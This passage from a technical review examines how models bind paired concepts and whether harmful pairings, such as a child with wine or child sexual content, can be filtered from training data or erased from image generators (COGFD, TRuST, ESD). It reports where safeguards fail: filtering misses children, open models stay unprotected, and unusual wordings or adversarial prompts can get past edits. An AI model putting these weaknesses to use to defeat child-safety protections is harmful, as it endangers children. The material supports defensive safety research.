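To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose identifier matches Bob's. The vectors b₂ and c₂ need not be equal, as long as the model treats them as a match.

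Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by replacing the activations for "France" with those for the first country in another passage. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand. They also swapped the apparent positions of the two people or of the two countries, and the answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching words by position.

The most direct test changed only the identifiers. The researchers averaged the difference between the second country's activations and the first country's over 500 samples. The countries varied across samples, so their content averaged out, leaving an estimate of c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their identifiers. As expected, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect. Swapping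 both sets restored the original matches, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Identifiers carry little or no information about content. In passages with three people, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The model was right 88% of the time with identifiers from other passages about capitals, 80% with identifiers from passages about people and their favourite foods, and 71% with identifiers from passages about colored shapes.

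Identifiers are therefore a poor target for a permanent edit, like the tags in "a red square and a blue circle". Feng and Steinhardt came close to testing what erasing them would do. In passages with two pairs, they subtracted the difference between the pairs' identifiers from the second pair, so that all four words had the same identifier. Accuracy for the passage as a whole fell to chance, which with two pairs means that the model still gives the correct partner about half the time, since the content of the words is intact.

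A careless edit could create a harmful pairing. If a passage says that a child has juice and an adult has wine, for example, swapping the drinks' identifiers would presumably make the model answer that the child has wine.

A conditional edit might do better. For example, whenever "wine" and "child" have matching identifiers, the edit could give "wine" a new one that matches nobody's. The model seems able to use new identifiers, because Feng and Steinhardt found that weighted sums of existing ones also worked if they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. But no experiment has tested whether such an edit can break one harmful pairing without changing the other pairings in the text.

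Models do not always use identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but got a different result on a multiple-choice task. They gave a model fine-tuned to follow instructions a passage that assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative". They then replaced the activations for the end of each option, and for the space after it, with those from a passage in which the letters were switched. This alone switched almost all the model's answers, even though the text at those positions was identical in both passages, so the activations for each option must have included its letter. A specific pairing might be easier to edit when one vector contains both parts in this way.

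### The order of the pairs

An identifier seems to encode order, among other things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used passages about seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They ran principal component analysis on the activations for the box names to find the directions along which those activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order the passage mentioned them, whatever their names.

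Moving the representation of Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer for the box's contents from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. Some steps repeated or skipped an object because each place in the order covers a range of values. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

An edit along this direction could not single out a harmful pairing. Blocking the third place, for example, would break whichever pairing came third, and deleting the direction would probably mix up all the boxes.

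### Three ways to find a partner

Order is only part of the explanation in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on ten tasks. They found that the models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds a partner by the pair's place in the order.
- The lexical mechanism finds it by the word in the question.
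- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

To separate the mechanisms, they used pairs of passages like these:

- First passage: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- Second passage: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second passage into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer to the first question.

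| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

In passages with 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the one it indicated. The other two mechanisms compensated for this imprecision, and how much each contributed depended on word order.

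Tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea", attention can carry information from "Tim" to "tea" but not back. The lexical mechanism therefore works for finding what Tim loves, because the token "tea" contains information about "Tim", but not for finding who loves tea. For questions like the second, the models relied on the reflexive mechanism.

To test whether the reflexive result arose simply because they had copied the answer, the researchers used a second passage whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Copying from the same layer no longer produced "cod", as expected if the activations there held a pointer to a word missing from the first passage. Copying from one layer later did produce "cod", so by then the activations contained the answer itself.

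Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds the three mechanisms together. Its predictions scored 0.94–0.96 for similarity to Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities on one task, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.42–0.46 for a formula that used position alone. As the amount of filler text grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially for the earlier groups.

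These results suggest that erasing order information would not reliably break a pairing, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms could still retrieve the partner. They also suggest that when a model is about to answer what the child is drinking, the final token's activations may contain both the word "child" and a pointer to "wine". An edit could block retrieval only when both are present. In a passage about a family dinner, this would not affect the pairing of the adult with wine or the child with juice.

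No experiment has tried such an edit. It would have to act in the right layers, because the answer has already arrived one layer later, and it would have to distinguish drinking wine from carrying it to the table. It would also cover only pairings stated in the text, because a model retrieves from its weights the facts it learned in training.

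## Whether a model rebuilds a missing pairing from its parts

An operator can try to keep a pairing out of a model by deleting every example of it from the training data, but this fails if the model can assemble the pairing from its parts. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle combinations that never appeared in training but whose parts did. Developers usually want as much of it as possible, because no dataset covers everything users ask for. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) looked at which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. Most possible combinations never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

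A good generator should be able to draw a melted apple even if its training data includes apples and melted objects but no melted apples. Filtering out a harmful pairing leaves the same kind of gap, and nothing in the remaining data indicates that the model should not fill it.

### A theorem about unseen pairings

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a simple class of models does with such gaps. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed set of features and learns only how to weight those features to get an output score. After standard training, the score for an input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training examples:

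f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

K is the dot product of two inputs' features, and training determines the weights a₁ to aₙ. The theorem assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. If each input has two parts, K has three possible values: K₀ for no shared parts, K₁ for one and K₂ for both.

The result follows from rewriting the last of these as

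K₂ = K₀ + 2(K₁ − K₀) + (K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀).

Take x to be a child with wine. Before weighting, every training example contributes K₀, plus K₁ − K₀ for each part it shares with x. It contributes the final bracket only if it shares both parts. Adding up the examples gives one term that depends only on the child, one that depends only on the wine, and one that depends on the pairing. (The constant from K₀ can go into either of the first two.) An unseen pairing shares both parts with no training example, so its last term is missing. The score is therefore:

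- f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ for a pairing that occurred in training
- f₁ + f₂ for a pairing that did not

Suppose a generator produces a pairing whenever its score, f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, exceeds 3, with f₁ = 2 for a child and f₂ = 2 for wine. If the training data never included a child with wine, f₁₂ = 0 and the score is 4, so the model still produces the pairing. If the data did include it and the model learned a positive f₁₂, deleting that term would also leave a score of 4.

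Suppressing the pairing without changing either part requires f₁₂ to be −1 or lower. This negative term is a representation of the pairing, so lasting suppression requires adding one. In this theory, a model can learn the term only from training examples that contain the pairing and teach the model to give it a low score. If anything later resets f₁₂ to zero, the pairing returns.

Changing the parts instead would affect harmless pairings. Suppose "adult" and "lemonade" also have values of 2, so that every pairing scores 4. In an additive model, the scores of the three harmless pairings determine the fourth:

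f(child, wine) = f(child, lemonade) + f(adult, wine) − f(adult, lemonade) = 4 + 4 − 4 = 4.

The overlapping pairs that an operator wants to keep thus help to determine the pairing that the operator wants to remove.

The operator could get around this by letting the harmless scores differ. If child and wine each have a value of 1, and adult and lemonade each have a value of 3, then a child with wine scores 2, a child with lemonade or an adult with wine scores 4, and an adult with lemonade scores 6, so only the harmful pairing falls below the threshold. But this requires adjusting everything that should still combine with a child or with wine, and it doesn't work for every set of targets. In Olah's example, no additive score can allow blue squares and red circles while blocking both red squares and blue circles.

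Real pictures have more than two parts. With three parts, the score also includes terms for any two that occurred together in training. For a picture of a child with wine at a wedding, the model could use what it learned from children at weddings and from wine at weddings. Only the terms that involve the child and the wine together would be missing.

### Where deep networks may differ

Even within the theory, unseen pairings often score too low. Training spreads the explanation of each example over all the available terms, so f₁₂ takes over some of what f₁ and f₂ should have learned. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They analysed a task in which the correct score is the sum of a value for each part, and proved that the score for an unseen pairing is the correct sum multiplied by

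m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S measures how strongly the representation encodes each part separately. It ranges from 0, if the representation encodes only whole pairings, to ½, if it encodes only parts. The number p counts how many values of each part appear with every possible partner in training. For S = 0.4, m is 0.67 when p = 1 and 0.89 when p = 4. A correct score of 4 would shrink to 2.7 when p = 1 and to 3.6 when p = 4, so the model would not produce the missing pairing with the less varied data. However, the leak also lowers the scores of harmless unseen pairings, and it weakens as the training data become more varied.

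Lippl and Stachenfeld checked these predictions in deep networks. In one test, each input showed two handwritten digits or two photographs side by side, and the network had to add the values assigned to them. An additive model predicted the networks' answers well. The answers for unseen pairings were too small by a roughly constant factor, which moved closer to 1 as the training set covered more combinations. Moving the two digits further apart also reduced the error, probably because the network then encoded them more separately.

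The theorem's assumptions may still fail in large models, partly because a kernel model's features never change, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. For example, the transformers that learned multiplicative binding from scratch could calculate an interaction component for a pairing they had never been given, so f₁₂ need not be zero for unseen pairings.

Real features also differ in how similar they are. A picture of a child with wine has more in common with a picture of a teenager with beer than with a picture of a dog with a bicycle. What a model learns about teenagers with beer could therefore carry over to children with wine. This could help or hinder removal, depending on whether the model learned to avoid the similar pairing or to produce it.

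The theorem describes a single score, not a whole image. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large models, and their theory gives no numerical limit on how far a deep network can depart from its predictions. The theorem is best read as a description of what a model does by default.

### Generalization favors additive codes

A related theorem describes what a model's representations must look like if generalization succeeds. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the activations are fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear readout for each feature on some of the possible combinations. The paper requires the readouts to be correct on all the other combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

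For two yes-or-no features, such as "child" and "wine", a permitted set contains three of the four combinations. A model might learn from pictures with neither, with only a child and with only wine, and then have to recognise both together. The theorem shows that the code must be additive, with orthogonal directions for the two parts (γ = 0 and α perpendicular to β in the notation of the earlier worked example). Conversely, such a code is enough for generalization under the same conditions.

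In this code, a linear edit can't remove the pairing without damaging the parts. A large interaction component would make a pairing easier to edit, but it would move the model away from the code that handles new harmless combinations best.

Trained models only partly meet the conditions. The researchers tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on artificial images with several varying features. Sums of feature vectors explained about 40–60% of the variance in the relevant part of the activations, compared with 12–42% for a randomly initialised model. Models with more additive codes were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation fits the theorem but doesn't prove that additivity caused the higher accuracy.

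The theorem covers only recognition, and only which features are present. It doesn't cover which features belong together, which matters for bound pairings. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested 26 vision models on binding and found no significant correlation between their accuracy and standard geometric measures of their activations. One DINOv2 model was 74.6% accurate at telling whether two arrangements differed, but only 30.2% accurate at picking the arrangement that matched a query.

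### How benchmarks hold out combinations

Benchmarks for compositional generalization keep some combinations out of the training data and test networks on them. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In its best-known split, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs also appear in longer phrases. The test includes commands such as "jump twice", and the recurrent networks of the time got nearly all of them wrong.

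COGS, from 2020, applies the same idea to the meaning of sentences. A noun may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. One version of the CLEVR image dataset limits cubes to four colors and cylinders to four others during training, then swaps the two sets for the test.

More recent studies vary how many combinations they hold out. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* For each pair of features, they trained on about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations, a share they call coverage, and included every individual value at least once. The table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations for one feature of each pair, usually the harder one, averaged over six training runs.

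| Pair of features | Feature scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Color and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
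| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Performance on most pairs improved sharply when the training images covered more combinations, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not help consistently. In a further test with about 15,000 training images in every condition, the models were right on about 40% of unseen combinations when each shape had appeared in an average of two colors. They were right on 59% to 100% with four colors, and always on 100% with six or more.

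Uselis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for recognition. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to name two features of each picture. When each feature had three values, and each value appeared in training with only two of the other feature's three values, accuracy was often far lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. For handwritten digits it fell by about 78%. In a still sparser setting, accuracy dropped by 60–80% even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Once training covered more than about 75% of combinations, accuracy on unseen ones exceeded 90% on most datasets, and the networks' codes became strongly additive.

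They also proved that if a code is perfectly additive and the vectors for the individual values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that is right about all the others. This works because a few known combinations determine the rest in an additive code, as in the lemonade example. When they tried this with CLIP, DINO and other pretrained models, accuracy exceeded 90% for some features but was much lower for others.

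These results suggest that deleting a single harmful pairing from the training data is a weak way to stop a model from producing it. "Child" and "wine" each occur with many other things in ordinary training data, so the model would be missing only one combination among many it has seen, which is the condition in which models generalize best. To make generalization fail through low coverage, the operator would also have to delete many other pairings of children and of wine, including those the removal was meant to preserve.

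### Pairings that models fail to build

Some pairings are harder for a model to build than others, so they should be easier to keep out. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained diffusion models with about 90 million parameters on computer-drawn scenes. They arranged pairs of features in 10-by-10 grids and removed up to eight of the ten diagonals from training, so that each individual value still appeared.

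Accuracy on the unseen pairings fell as more diagonals were missing. Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 100,000 raised accuracy but did not stop this decline. The models generalized best on object colors, followed by counts, then spatial relations. With half of the combinations missing, wrong colors were usually similar to the right one and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong positions were scattered. This scatter suggests that the models had not learned the spatial relation as something they could combine with a new color.

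In one experiment that closely resembles a co-occurrence pairing, the model had to draw two everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, such as two laptops. As the number of missing pairs grew, it often drew only one object or got the second one wrong. The same failure made the unedited Stable Diffusion look safer than it was.

In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, even plentiful coverage didn't help with shape and count. At 75% coverage, the models drew the right shape in only 10.0% of unseen combinations and the right number of objects in 46.4%. Most of these pictures contained objects that had merged, which the measuring software counts as one, so part of the failure may come from how the models space objects.

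A target that depends on a relation, such as a child holding the wine rather than sitting near it, may therefore be harder for a model to generate than one that only requires both to appear. An operator shouldn't rely on this difficulty, because it also affects harmless relations and repeated attempts can still produce the target image. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

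The pairings a model can build depend on more than its training data. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained image generators on the same scenes of one to three objects and varied only how the models received the objects' locations. A model given a grid that marked every object could place up to seven objects, while one given a list of locations could place no more than three.

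The successful model worked locally. What it drew at each point depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the locations specified nearby. When Bradley built this structure into the model that received a list, its limit rose from three objects to nine. She also proved that complete locality of this kind is equivalent to drawing each region independently. For a child on the left and wine on the right, the probability of a picture x would be

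p(x | child, wine) = p(left | child) · p(right | wine) · p(rest).

The model can learn each factor from pictures that contain only one of the two parts. To avoid the pairing, it would have to make the right side of the picture depend on whether a child is on the left. This would break the factorization, just as a negative f₁₂ breaks additivity.

Text prompts rarely divide an image so neatly, since a style can affect every pixel. Bradley found little of this separation between conditions in the pixels of SDXL, a widely used image generator, but did find evidence of it in the model's internal features. Developers of the largest generators do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether an unusual pairing was missing from it, which makes it harder to say which pairings these models build from parts.

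### Leaving one part out

If removing the pairing from the data is not enough, a developer can remove one of its parts. In the theorem, a part that never occurred in training contributes no term of its own. A model that learned about wine but not children would give a child with wine a score of 2, below the threshold of 3. But it would also give a child with lemonade a score of 2, so it would lose every pairing with a child.

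Small generators seem to do worse with missing values than with missing combinations. In Sethi and colleagues' tests of position and size at 75% coverage, the models placed objects correctly in all unseen combinations of familiar values, but in only 3.7% of cases when the requested position was outside the training range. Accuracy on the requested size also fell, from 99.7% to 8.9%, even though the sizes were familiar, so a missing part can affect how a model draws the parts that remain.

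Child-safety organisations recommend this kind of separation because generative models can produce child sexual abuse material without having trained on any. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and All Tech Is Human, names the ability to combine concepts as one cause. It advises developers of open-source models to do their best to keep depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. The advice covers images, video and audio, and the guidelines rate its expected effect as significant.

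Thorn says eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have committed to the principles behind these guidelines. Its progress update, *Safety by Design* (2025), reported that several leading companies had filtered abuse material from training datasets. It warned that this "isn't enough", because a model may still combine harmless pictures of children with adult content, and called for more companies to address that risk. The update relies partly on company-supplied information that Thorn did not verify.

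Training two models on separate datasets could preserve both parts, but each model would have only one. In the wine example, one model could illustrate children's books and the other could make wine advertisements, but neither could draw a family dinner at which the adults have wine and the children have juice. For adult sexual content, few legitimate uses require both parts together, so separating the parts rules out far fewer of them.

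### A test with children and glasses

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measured how much protection a model gains when developers filter children out of its training data. Because experiments with the real target would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, in which "wearing glasses" stood in for sexual content.

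They first needed a way to find the pictures of children, so they compared more than 20 automatic detectors, which used the picture, the caption or both, on two collections of images that people had labelled. The best detector found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one collection but also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without any. In a dataset of billions of images, missing 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in place.

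Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, CC3M (about 2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (about 34 million). They used the same detector for both datasets because the one that performed best on LAION-Face would have been too slow and expensive. They estimated that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. Apart from the data, they trained the filtered and unfiltered models as similarly as possible. Human raters then judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

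Filtering made such images harder to produce but did not prevent them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering offers limited protection for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and none for open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The experiment does not show how much of this was due to compositional generalization. Some of the children the detector missed may have been wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have trained on a few examples of the pairing itself. A separate test avoided this problem by using a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model never drew the character in the trials, which suggests that leaving a part out of the training data completely can work for a closed model. The researchers still conclude that even perfect filtering would not protect an open model.

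Glasses are also a much simpler concept than the content the filtering is meant to prevent, and the models were smaller than commercial ones. The researchers expect larger datasets to weaken the protection further, because the same detector would miss more children and the models would generalize better.

The filter deleted 27.2% of the images in CC3M, but only about 7% of the dataset showed a child, so roughly three quarters of the deleted images did not. To see what the models had lost, Creţu and colleagues generated 50 images each for "woman", "mother" and "playground".

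The model trained on LAION-Face got worse at generating playgrounds, but the one trained on CC3M did not. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a visible face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of those pictures too. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough playground pictures may have remained for the model to learn from.

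Mothers did not become harder to generate, but they looked older in both filtered models. In the model trained on LAION-Face, women and mothers also appeared more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. A standard measure of overall image quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer relying on it could miss this damage.

A more precise filter did not solve the problem. The researchers tried detectors that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more stylised. With CC3M, however, the model now produced fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. An earlier generator's developers went further and removed all pictures of people from the training data, and then could not get it to draw a person in any image, harmful or harmless.

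## Erasing pairings from image generators

If a generator can build a pairing from its parts, the operator has to edit the generator to remove it. Most editing methods target a single concept, and applying them to a pairing usually damages at least one of its parts. Nie and colleagues designed a method for pairings, COGFD, that largely avoids this damage, and two other groups proposed further methods in 2026. Most of the precise measurements concern a harmless kind of pairing, an object drawn in a particular style.

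### Why single-concept methods damage the parts

At every step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the provisional picture, and the prompt influences that prediction. Let ε(c) be the prediction with prompt c, and ε(∅) the prediction with an empty prompt. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, the 2023 method ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for c becomes

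ε(∅) − η(ε(c) − ε(∅)),

where η sets the strength of the edit. The prompt then steers the picture away from the concept it names.

Two other early methods redirect the concept instead. According to *Concept Corrector* (2025), Concept Ablation trains the model to draw an "anchor" concept in place of the target, and UCE aligns the target's vectors with an anchor's in the attention layers. UCE needs no training because it directly calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to regions of the picture.

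As a simplification, suppose the model's response to a prompt is the sum of its responses to the words, c for "child" and w for "wine". With η = 1, ESD trains the response to "child with wine" to change from c + w to −(c + w). The smallest change to the two single-word responses that achieves this turns the response to "child" into −w and the response to "wine" into −c, so neither word produces its own concept any more.

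UCE changes matrices that multiply the prompt's vectors, so, like other linear edits, it can separate the pairing from its parts only if the text encoder's output includes an interaction component.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, describe a similar problem with single concepts. Some methods delete the target's direction from the cross-attention layers, which also deletes visual structure that the target shares with related concepts. Their method instead adjusts the direction using a small bank of concepts to keep. They tested it on objects, styles and celebrities, not on pairings. A pairing would be a harder case, since much of what it shares with other concepts is the features it combines.

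### How COGFD works

COGFD first collects different versions of the pairing. Nie and colleagues give GPT-4 a theme and a starting phrase, such as "kids drink wine", and it returns a graph with three kinds of links. One kind connects the starting phrase to its parts (kid, drink, wine), another to equivalent phrases, such as "children consume wine", and the third to phrases that the starting phrase includes, such as "minor imbibes wine". The graph also lists alternatives for each part, such as "toddler" and "rosé".

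A second copy of GPT-4 reviews the result. In one case, it flagged the phrase "youth drinks beverage", which would have included a child drinking lemonade, and the first copy changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". The new phrases can then be starting points for another round.

The second stage fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. For any prompt p, COGFD measures how far the edited model has moved from the original:

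D(p) = Σ ‖ε_new(xₜ, p, t) − ε_old(xₜ, p, t)‖.

Here xₜ is the provisional picture at step t, and the sum covers only the early steps, when the composition forms. The method repeatedly picks a pairing m from the graph, looks up its parts c₁ to cₖ, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)).

The first term falls as the predictions for the pairing move away from the original ones, and the second rises if the predictions for the parts do the same. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1. Before training, every D is zero, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

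The exponentials limit the damage because the first term can lower the loss by at most 0.1, however far the pairing moves. The second term cancels that gain once the parts have moved by a total of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. The push on the pairing also weakens as D(m) grows. Plain gradient ascent has no such limit, and it badly damaged unrelated concepts when Lu and colleagues used it.

This training pushes the model away from examples of the pairing while preserving the individual parts, which can create the negative interaction term that lasting suppression requires. However, the loss does not specify what the model should draw instead. It also has no term for overlapping pairs, such as a child with lemonade, so whether the model can still draw them depends on how the edit generalizes.

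### Measurements on objects and styles

Nie and colleagues took their most precise measurements on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 objects with 50 painting styles and provides classifiers for both. One target is "cat in sketch style". These are true pairings, although a style affects the whole picture, unlike a second object such as a glass of wine.

One study edited Stable Diffusion v1.5 and measured the average CLIP score, multiplied by 100, before and after. The score fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased pairings and from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts. A score of 22.4 is hard to interpret alone, because a picture of a cat in the wrong style still matches half the prompt.

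The graph contributed to the result. Removing the links from pairings to their parts lowered the score for the parts to 25.0, because the loss no longer protected them. Without the links to equivalent phrases, the score for the pairings fell only to 27.7.

They also varied which steps the loss covered, where step 1,000 is pure noise and step 0 is the finished picture. The last column shows the Erase-Retain Score, which is the change for the pairings divided by the change for the parts.

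| Steps in the loss | CLIP score, pairings | CLIP score, parts | Erase-Retain Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.13 | 31.40 | – |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 | 2.78 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 | 1.66 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 | 2.75 |
| 750–1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 | 8.19 |
| 990–1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 | 6.90 |

The parts degraded by about the same amount whichever steps the loss covered, although Nie and colleagues conclude that targeting the early steps preserves them better. The choice of steps mainly changed how much of the pairing the edit removed, and the ten noisiest steps were enough for most of that effect. The Erase-Retain Score also varied a good deal between runs, with a spread of ±3.35 around 8.19.

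Another of their metrics is the correlation between the two CLIP scores during fine-tuning. A weak correlation is meant to show that fine-tuning has separated the pairing from its parts, and they report that it was weakest for COGFD. But this metric ignores the size of the changes. If the parts' score fell one point for every ten points the pairing's score fell, the correlation would be perfect even though the edit had mostly spared the parts.

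### Overlapping pairs

The most informative test concerns overlapping pairs. Nie and colleagues combined ten objects with ten styles to make 100 target pairs. For each target, they fine-tuned the model until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of that target, then checked the remaining pairs.

The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent. It also includes two other single-concept methods: SalUn, which changes only the parameters with the largest gradients for the target, and Forget-Me-Not, which reduces the target's weight in the attention layers.

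| Method | Object, when the pair shares the erased object | Object, when it shares neither part | Style, when the pair shares the erased style | Style, when it shares neither part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
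| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

The single-concept methods reached the target but damaged different parts of the overlapping pairs. SalUn kept the object but lost the style in more than half of these pairs. Forget-Me-Not did more damage to the object, and ESD damaged both. COGFD scored about one point lower on objects and five points lower on styles for overlapping pairs than for pairs that shared neither part with the erased pairing.

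Nie and colleagues' stopping rule required both the cat and the sketch style to disappear from the output for the prompt "cat in sketch style". Removing only the pairing would allow a cat in another style, or a sketch of something else. Their results therefore show that the edited model can still produce each part from other prompts, but not that it can keep one part when a user asks for both. An operator would probably prefer the prompt "child with wine" to produce a child without wine rather than an unrelated picture.

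The damage outside the benchmark was small. After erasing the pairing of children and flowers, Nie and colleagues tested the model on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, using FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The model's FID against real photographs rose from 14.55 to 14.91, compared with 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE.

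### Ten harmful themes

Nie and colleagues built HarmfulCmb, a dataset of harmful pairings with ten themes, including underage drinking, weapons in schools, smoking during pregnancy, and Muslims with pork. Each theme has 100 prompts, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers kept only if the resulting pictures matched the theme. They used one prompt per theme for the edit and the other 99 for testing.

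COGFD produced the fewest inappropriate pictures in all ten themes. The comparison favoured it, because the other methods received only one phrase, while COGFD could expand that phrase into a graph. The results therefore show that the whole system works better, but not how much of the advantage comes from the loss function. Related language models also produced both the graph and the test prompts. For "kids drink wine", the graph contains "minor imbibes wine" and the test includes "minor sipping alcohol at a party". A user trying to get around the edit might choose less predictable words.

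Covering different wordings matters. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which researchers erased a single broad concept, such as "mammal", and then prompted for something more specific, such as a poodle. Models edited with six methods that change the weights still scored between 81 and 84, compared with 92 for the unedited model, so most of the target content still appeared. A pairing has more wordings to cover, since five words for a child and five for wine give 25 combinations.

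Nie and colleagues measured overlapping pairs for objects and styles but not for the harmful themes. They give no accuracy figures for an adult with wine or a child with lemonade after erasing underage drinking, and they did not test cases like the family dinner.

The COGFD experiments did not test whether someone could recover an erased pairing by searching for unusual inputs or by fine-tuning the model again. They also used only Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is several generations old. Some newer generators, such as FLUX, process text and image together and have no separate cross-attention layers, so COGFD would need changes to work on them.

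### Editing fewer parameters

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, propose a more selective method, TRuST, which changes only the individual cross-attention weights that most affect the CLIP score between a picture and the target prompt. It searches for these weights again after every training step, because the important weights change as the model adapts. For pairings, the researchers recommend a loss that makes the noise predictions less sensitive to the selected weights. A second term preserves the model's predictions for a set of harmless concepts.

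TRuST lowered the CLIP score for an erased pairing from 31.3 to 19.3, while other prompts scored 30.4. With four pairings erased at once, including "child drinking alcohol" and "drunk person driving a car", the erased pairings scored 21.1 and other prompts scored 30.7. TRuST took 60 training steps, compared with 150 for COGFD, and Mansi and colleagues report that it kept scores for the individual parts of a pairing closer to their original values than COGFD did.

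The TRuST paper criticises COGFD for working only in the scenarios its graph covers. The concern is reasonable, but the paper's own tests of deliberate recovery covered only nudity, a single concept. A search for adversarial prompts succeeded in 1.2–1.8% of attempts against TRuST, depending on the loss, compared with 79.7% against the unedited model. Thirty steps of fine-tuning on 349 nude images raised the success rate of another set of prompts only from 0.27% to 0.38%.

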